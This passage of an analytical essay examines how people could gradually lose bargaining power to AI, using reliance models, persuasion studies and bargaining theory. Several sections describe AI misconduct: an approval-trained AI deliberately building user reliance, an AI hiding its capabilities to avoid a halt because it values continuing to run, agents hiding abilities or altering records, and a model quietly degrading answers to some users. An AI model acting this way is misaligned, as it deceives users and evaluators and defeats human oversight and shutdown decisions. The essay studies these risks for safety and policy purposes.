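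Flattery can mislead even a careful user. Suppose someone thinks a theory is 60% likely to be true and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot offers three pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the theory were true than if it were false. The user's odds rise from 1.5 to 12, a probability of 92%. This reasoning would be sound if the evidence were a fair sample, but the chatbot picked only evidence that agreed with the user and would have done the same for a false theory. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which such a user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

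The figures from *Who's in Charge?* cover one company's product for one week, and the classifiers used to produce them make mistakes. The researchers also couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next or see what the user did afterwards, so the true rate of harm could be higher than the rate they detected.

A bigger limitation for questions of bargaining power is that the study measures distortion, not dependence on a single source. If everyone in a country took accurate, respectful advice from the same company, the classifiers would find almost nothing wrong, yet the company could mislead the whole country the next day. We therefore can't infer from the low rates whether society is keeping its ability to judge. A high rate of deference wouldn't prove that society is losing that ability, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the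 stars because they have GPS, whom they don't consider disempowered.

People do not follow AI advice automatically, either. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports that in a pension experiment with 400 people, those who started further from the AI's recommendation mostly stayed further from it. A difference of 10 units at the start was still about 9 after they saw the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships, but also an experiment in which participants rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

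### How advice could reduce what a person can secure alone

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that an AI that can only talk may become unsafe over a long relationship, even though people can ignore a single answer. For example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, they follow every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

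In Oberman's model, ε is the share of decisions on which a person simply does what the adviser recommends. A message can raise this share by a fraction η of the distance left to 1, and it decays by a fraction δ each round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Suppose a driver at first follows the adviser's directions on none of her trips, with η = 0.2 and no decay. After one, two and three rounds, she follows them on 20%, 36% and 49% of her trips. If the adviser then turned against her, she could be sure of getting where she wanted on only 51% of them. She still wants to go to the same places, and every route so far may have been excellent. Oberman measures her power by what she could secure whatever the adviser said. This is close to a disagreement point, except that the adviser is still there and may be misleading her.

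An AI trained to win users' approval could have a reason to encourage this reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance loses 0.1 in approval because it is slightly less useful than the best answer. It then gains 0.01 in each later round, because a reliant user questions the answers less. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. If the AI sends the message in the first round of a 15-round session, the discounted gains total 0.097, which is less than the approval lost. In a 16-round session they total 0.102, so building reliance increases approval overall. A 15-round test would therefore miss the behaviour, even though the AI has the same aims in both sessions.

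Oberman finds that regularly wiping out accumulated reliance can remove the incentive to build it, if the sessions are short enough. Setting a fixed limit on ε, such as by having doctors diagnose every fifth patient without AI, restricts how much a bad adviser could take from then on. Neither measure reverses what people have already done on its advice or restores skills that have faded from disuse.

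This result is theoretical, and in the model people can only follow a recommendation or keep to their original plan. In practice, people often use a recommendation to make a new plan. A driver who hears an odd one might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The assumption that reliant users give more approval is plausible and fits the ratings in *Who's in Charge?*, but nobody has measured how quickly reliance grows. The pension experiment suggests that it grows slowly when people get advice only once.

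### When nobody can check the work

A minister who distrusts an AI system may still have to accept its answer. Suppose the system forecasts that a tax on data centres would eliminate 100,000 jobs. To test the forecast, the ministry would need the data, economists who could build their own forecast, and enough time before the vote. If the ministry closed its forecasting unit years ago, the minister may suspect the figure is too high but have no better one to give parliament. Checking would be even harder if the system hid its abilities or altered its records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

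People are also poor judges of whether AI is helping them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason not to rely on user satisfaction surveys.

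Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to misleading posts on X, shows how people can come to depend on AI for help with checking claims. Contributors propose notes and rate each other's, and X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems have been able to propose notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 a single AI writer, which their own team at SpaceXAI runs, produced 52% of the notes that X displayed.

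Human raters still decide which notes appear, which is a real check. But 42% of the posts with a displayed note had only AI-written ones, so raters had no displayed human note to compare them with. If people gradually stopped writing notes, raters could still reject bad ones, but they would depend on AI to find the evidence. So far, AI seems to have added to people's work more than replaced it. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI began writing them, and 30% of the posts with a displayed note had only human-written ones.

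### Rival sources, better information and distrust

The same abilities that make AI persuasive can leave people better informed. In three experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 13 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, compared with control groups. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that British participants learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves.

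AI can also write corrections that people with different politics accept. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on Community Notes for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI's notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. The ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, though agreement among people who usually disagree is a fairly demanding test.

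Rival AI systems protect people from false claims only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three systems each miss 20% of false claims independently, all three will miss the same claim only 0.8% of the time. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because their developers used the same training data, the figure could be close to 20%. Their answers will probably differ most on questions where their owners' interests differ, and least on whether governments should restrict AI companies in general. If users prefer chatbots that agree with them, developers may also compete to make theirs more flattering.

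Public distrust of AI offers limited protection against AI persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which the label did not make a message less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes other experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought an AI had written it. This may be because they see AI as impartial.

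It works better to warn people that developers or users can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this warning in two studies with 3,208 people. Participants who read it changed their opinions roughly half as much as those who did not. The warning did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI, so they could presumably still benefit from using it. However, they read the warning just before the conversation, and people might stop noticing one they saw every day.

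Distrusting everything would not help much either. A public that believed no source would be hard to deceive, but it would also ignore a true report that a company had rigged its forecasts, so the company would lose nothing by being found out.

### Telling useful reliance from dominance

In two hypothetical hospitals, doctors use AI to diagnose patients. In both, the diagnoses are 95% accurate and nearly all the doctors say the AI helps. Investigators slip 20 wrong AI recommendations into a set of test cases, then have the doctors work through another set without AI.

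| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with AI | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors catch | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Accuracy without AI | 88% | 60% |

The first hospital's reliance on AI is useful. The second would be in serious trouble if its supplier made a mistake or raised its price. Measuring its accuracy or its doctors' satisfaction would not have revealed this. Poor results without AI are not enough to prove dominance, since few hospitals could manage without electricity either. If an unrelated system could check the second hospital's diagnoses and catch 16 of the 20 errors, the hospital would depend on AI without depending entirely on one supplier.

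For a government, the most informative cases would be those where the AI's supplier stood to gain from its advice. Investigators could look for times when officials rejected advice that favoured the supplier, and check whether the officials turned out to be right. If officials never rejected such advice, it might have been excellent, or they might have been unable to judge it. To find out which, investigators could plant errors that favoured the supplier, as in the hospital test, and ask unrelated AI systems and human experts the same questions.

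People discover some mistakes without any test. A driver who relies heavily on GPS can still notice when it fails, because she ends up in the wrong town. But a minister who drops a tax because of a forecast never learns how many jobs the tax would have eliminated. Dominance would therefore be hardest to detect in decisions like the minister's, and none of the experiments on persuasion or advice has tested people who make such decisions.

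## Whether to act early: indicators, safeguards and timing

If people can't easily tell that they are losing leverage, waiting for proof could be dangerous. But acting early on a poorly understood problem could waste money or protect the wrong things. Researchers disagree about how much of the work should wait.

### The case for waiting

Tom Davidson makes the case for waiting in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A gradual loss of influence would give people years to study it, and they would have much more capable AI to help them respond. If nearly everyone were losing out, nearly everyone would want to fix it. By contrast, a coup or an AI takeover might be too late to stop by the time people recognised it, and the plotters or the AI would be fighting back.

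Davidson also doubts that the problem would last. It is most distinctive if AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power, and he thinks this middle state may be unstable. Society could put millions of AIs to work on alignment research for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation could align the next better. If they sabotaged the work, people would face power-seeking AI, which he agrees is an urgent problem.

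This argument relies on people noticing the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had ceded authority. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, gave a reason to expect this in an August 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He imagines a long, comfortable period in which goods and services get cheaper and the machine economy keeps doubling, with no trouble until land or power becomes scarce again. If he is right, people would see no warning in their living standards until they had little left to bargain with.

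Duvenaud wants better forecasting, government and coordination before that happens. But he also says that research on sudden loss of control is still badly underfunded, and that progress on gradual loss of control is much harder to make. Although he puts the chance of disaster by 2100 at 70 to 80%, these are reasons a researcher might work on something else first.

### Why a later deal would be worse

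Waiting also changes the terms people can get. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains why a declining state may attack a rising one even if it never expects its rival to attack. It fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival was stronger. The rival could offer to keep today's terms, but there is a commitment problem because nothing would hold it to that offer later.

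Mohseni applies the idea to AI. Suppose people can still halt the development of more capable and independent AI, which would preserve a deal that gives them 60 units and the AI 40. Continuing would raise the total to 200, but the AI could then produce 150 alone, while people could produce only 10 without it. If each side received what it could produce alone plus half of the remaining 40, people would get 30 instead of 60.

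| | People get | AI gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Continue without a binding agreement | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Continue with a binding agreement | 70 | 130 | 200 |

People halt because they get 60 by halting and only 30 otherwise, so 100 units of possible gain are lost. Any binding split that gave people between 60 and 160 would have been better for both sides. But if the AI promised them 70 without a binding agreement, it could gain 40 by breaking the promise once it was stronger, so people have no reason to believe it.

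A sufficiently aligned AI would offer people good terms without a binding agreement. However, the better people's present deal is, the more aligned the AI must be before continuing is worth the risk. In the earlier example of a fully independent AI with a capability of 10, an alignment of about 0.84 was enough to keep people at their old welfare of 0.63. If halting would give them 0.8, the alignment needed to justify continuing rises to about 0.91. Moderate alignment can therefore make a halt more likely, because it improves the deal people would keep by halting.

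The example treats people as a single party that can halt AI everywhere, which no government can do. It also describes a later stage than today's. Today, people mostly bargain with AI companies, and courts can enforce those companies' contracts. That is a good reason to seek binding agreements now, before courts and governments depend on the systems they would have to restrain.

### Why a gradual decline might not provoke a halt

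In the example, people lose half their share in one step. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one step than the two sides would save by not fighting. For instance, if a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, a sufficiently patient state will fight when it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points at once.

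Smaller shifts may never lead to a fight. Powell describes a model, also by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding. Conceding is never worse for it than fighting at that moment, but each concession reduces what it could win by fighting later. It fights only if a concession would change the odds abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

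States sometimes refuse small concessions. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Fearon thinks this distrust may have contributed to the costly war that followed.

People could lose leverage to AI gradually, through a series of small concessions. They would avoid a damaging confrontation, but they might never reach a step at which refusing was worth the consequences. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects a more abrupt change because AI capabilities could increase in sudden jumps. People would then have a clearer reason to halt but less time to do it. In both cases, they would do better to agree on terms beforehand.

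### Capability limits and concealment

A government might halt any AI that scored above some limit on a capability test. Mohseni shows how this could backfire by giving a highly capable AI a reason to hide its ability. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI, hiding its ability subtracts 20 whether or not it is caught, and evaluators detect the deception 30% of the time. Hiding is then worth an average of 50 (70% of 100, minus 20), while an honest result leads to a halt and is worth nothing. Evaluators would have to catch more than 80% of attempts to make honesty the better choice.

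An aligned AI would also have an incentive to hide its capabilities if it valued continuing to operate, perhaps because it expected to do a lot of good. So all highly capable AIs would score low, and people couldn't tell from the score or the hiding which of them were misaligned. The result assumes that such AIs are fairly uncommon, since otherwise people might halt even an AI with a low score. It also assumes that an AI can underperform on purpose, which researchers have already got language models to do. A company that had spent billions on a model would have a similar incentive to choose easy tests.

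A rule that also considered other evidence would weaken the incentive to hide capabilities. Suppose a capable AI could continue if it passed separate checks of its alignment and its customers showed that they could manage without it. If it had a 60% chance of satisfying the rule, an honest result would be worth 60, more than the 50 it could get by hiding. An AI that was likely to fail would still hide, but hiding would be a sign that something was wrong.

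Secrecy about strength has led to war between people too. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise and knew their army was better than Russia thought. Fearon explains that they couldn't prove their army's strength without revealing how they planned to win. Russia, confident of its own strength, refused to make real concessions.

### What could be measured

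Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that there is no widely accepted measure of lost human influence. They propose tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition. If AI systems take two of the seats, the three remaining people can still settle any decision by agreeing. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide without any person, and the two remaining people need an AI's vote to decide anything.

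Moon and Boudreaux would record how many such groups exist, how small the smallest are, and who belongs to them. At the extreme, one small group decides everything. Counting seats would miss an AI that selects the options a committee sees. They treat this selection as a separate way for people to lose influence.

Figures on AI adoption are even less informative. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who use AI for all their code may not have lost any influence that matters. The post suggests testing whether overseers catch cases they should flag, as the planted errors do in the two hypothetical hospitals. A reply to the post adds that overseers who spot an error may still fail to act, for instance because they fear liability. A good test would therefore also check whether anyone reverses the decision.

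| What to measure | How to measure it | A sign of lost leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Human work the supply chain still needs | How long data centres and chip factories could run without staff | Weeks become years |
| Difficulty of replacing an AI service | Time and cost of a real switch or a practice one | The Pentagon's seven months become two years |
| Decisions people can overturn | Share of planted errors that officials find and reverse, and how quickly | Reversals become rarer or slower |

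Each measure could mislead if read carelessly. If a chip factory cut its staff by 90% but still couldn't run without the remaining technicians, people as a whole would have lost less leverage than the job losses suggested. And, as with the Pentagon, a ministry that could change AI suppliers quickly might still be unable to work without AI, so it would need to practise both.

The ability to recover needs to be measured separately from current influence, which Sienicki and Sienicki rate from 0 (none that matters) to 1 (a lot). An agency at 0.4 that could return decisions to people within six months might be in less danger than one at 0.7 that had lost everyone who knew how to do so. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds among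 their research priorities.

### The proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index

In the August 2025 interview, Duvenaud told Wiblin that his coauthor Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud said the index was hard to define because the researchers would have to specify what a group wants, then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

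In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, and this was not among them. The closest was an AI Diffusion Index of 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI. It may be useful, but it has the same weakness as other adoption figures. An informal website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government.

As another kind of early warning, Duvenaud and others, including the AI researcher Alec Radford, were training a language model only on text written before about 1930. They planned to test how well it predicted later headlines, improve the method, and then apply it to a current model to forecast the 2030s. This is a clever way to check forecasts without waiting ten years. But every society in the historical text needed human workers and soldiers, so a method that worked for 1940 might fail in a world that no longer needs them.

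### What the main safeguards would preserve

| Safeguard | Leverage it preserves | Chief cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control of compute | The ability to withhold chips or shut AI down | The controllers gain power over everyone else |
| Tested ability to work without AI | A better disagreement point | Staff and equipment that look idle |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | An income without wages or yearly state payments | A great deal of money for little control |
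| Strong AI for several branches of government | Independent judgement | More systems to pay for and protect |
| Binding commitments | Today's bargaining position, carried into the future | Bad terms become hard to correct |

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects to letting a few organisations control access to AI. He cites an Anthropic policy under which its model could have given worse answers, without disclosing it, to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski sees a deeper problem in the company's assumption that it had the right to make the decision.

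He is writing about private companies, but a public body with the same control could abuse it too. Whoever holds the chokepoint has leverage over AI, so it matters a great deal how many independent parties have to agree. Suppose five bodies share control of a shutdown. Each has a 10% chance of supporting a wrongful shutdown and a 20% chance of refusing a necessary one.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that a wrongful shutdown goes ahead | Chance that a necessary one fails |
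|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three of the five to agree works well, but only because their mistakes are independent. If one president appointed three of them, it would be little better than control by one person. Konwinski would instead create a research commons with its own large supply of computing power, so that scientists could study the most advanced AI without joining a private lab. That would spread knowledge, but it would not let anyone stop a dangerous system.

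The ability to work without AI is an ordinary safeguard and probably the most neglected. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, people got 15 units less once this fallback had decayed, so keeping it was worth up to 15 units a year, even if they never used it. But a hospital that keeps extra doctors pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone who bargains with the same supplier. Governments would probably have to require this spare capacity or pay for it. Powell adds that states may prefer a fight to the cost of deterring an enemy forever. Voters could similarly tire of paying for readiness and either demand a halt to AI or, more likely, let readiness lapse.

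Davidson sketches a plan for ownership in which the state taxes AI and gives everyone some of the money. The law would require people to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so the state would not have to redistribute income every year. At a 5% return, an income of $5,000 a year requires $100,000 of capital per person, or about $34 trillion for 340 million Americans, roughly what the country produces in a year. Access to the best investments is also a problem. A commenter on his post pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Like the members of the pension fund, small shareholders would have little say over what the AI did.

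Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests. Courts and legislatures need such systems most urgently, because they have to check the executive. A judge whose own system could test a ministry's forecast would be harder to mislead, and so would a parliament with a system from another supplier. But this would also create more powerful systems that somebody could steal or misuse. If one company supplied all the branches of government, it could become better informed than any of them.

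### Making promises hold

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not crush them after gaining a decisive lead in AI. One method is a costly signal, where the United States would lose something by making a promise of restraint or by breaking it. The other is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break.

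Both methods could help with the 70–130 split. The AI's side would gain 40 by breaking that agreement. If it had first deposited assets worth 50, which people would keep if it cheated, it would instead lose 10. But a much stronger AI might be able to take the deposit back. A foreclosure guarantee would have to remove that ability too, for instance by leaving essential equipment permanently under other people's control. Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes given up part of their new strength to give others less reason to attack them.

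Davidson describes two obstacles. First, to verify that another country's AI will keep an agreement, an AI would have to inspect its code and training data. The other country might refuse for fear of spying, and it would want to verify the inspecting AI first, which raises the same problem. Second, the strongest guarantees might require countries to hand military power to an AI that enforced the agreement. This would protect people from a broken promise, but they would depend completely on that AI.

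A commitment also settles terms before anyone knows much about the world it will govern. A law that gave people a fixed sum each year could look generous in 2027 and be worthless thirty years later, while a share of output would grow with the economy. People would need a way to revise the agreement that the stronger side couldn't use to rewrite it.

### Which work can wait

Whether to wait depends mostly on how much more a safeguard would cost later. Suppose one costs $2 million now or $10 million after the danger becomes clear. If it would still work then, waiting is cheaper on average as long as the chance of needing it is below 20%. If it would no longer be available, the $2 million has to be weighed against everything the safeguard could have protected.

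Davidson's advice therefore makes sense for the details of taxing AI profits, since nobody yet knows which companies will earn them, and for much of the research on how AI might change culture. It is much weaker for binding commitments and joint control of compute. People can obtain these only by bargaining, and Mohseni points out that they would be bargaining from a weaker position later.

Practical skills are also worth preserving early, even if no AI ever seeks power. A country can write a new tax law in a year, but training a doctor takes about ten. If a country stopped teaching doctors to work without AI and later reversed that decision, it would also need to find people who could still teach them.
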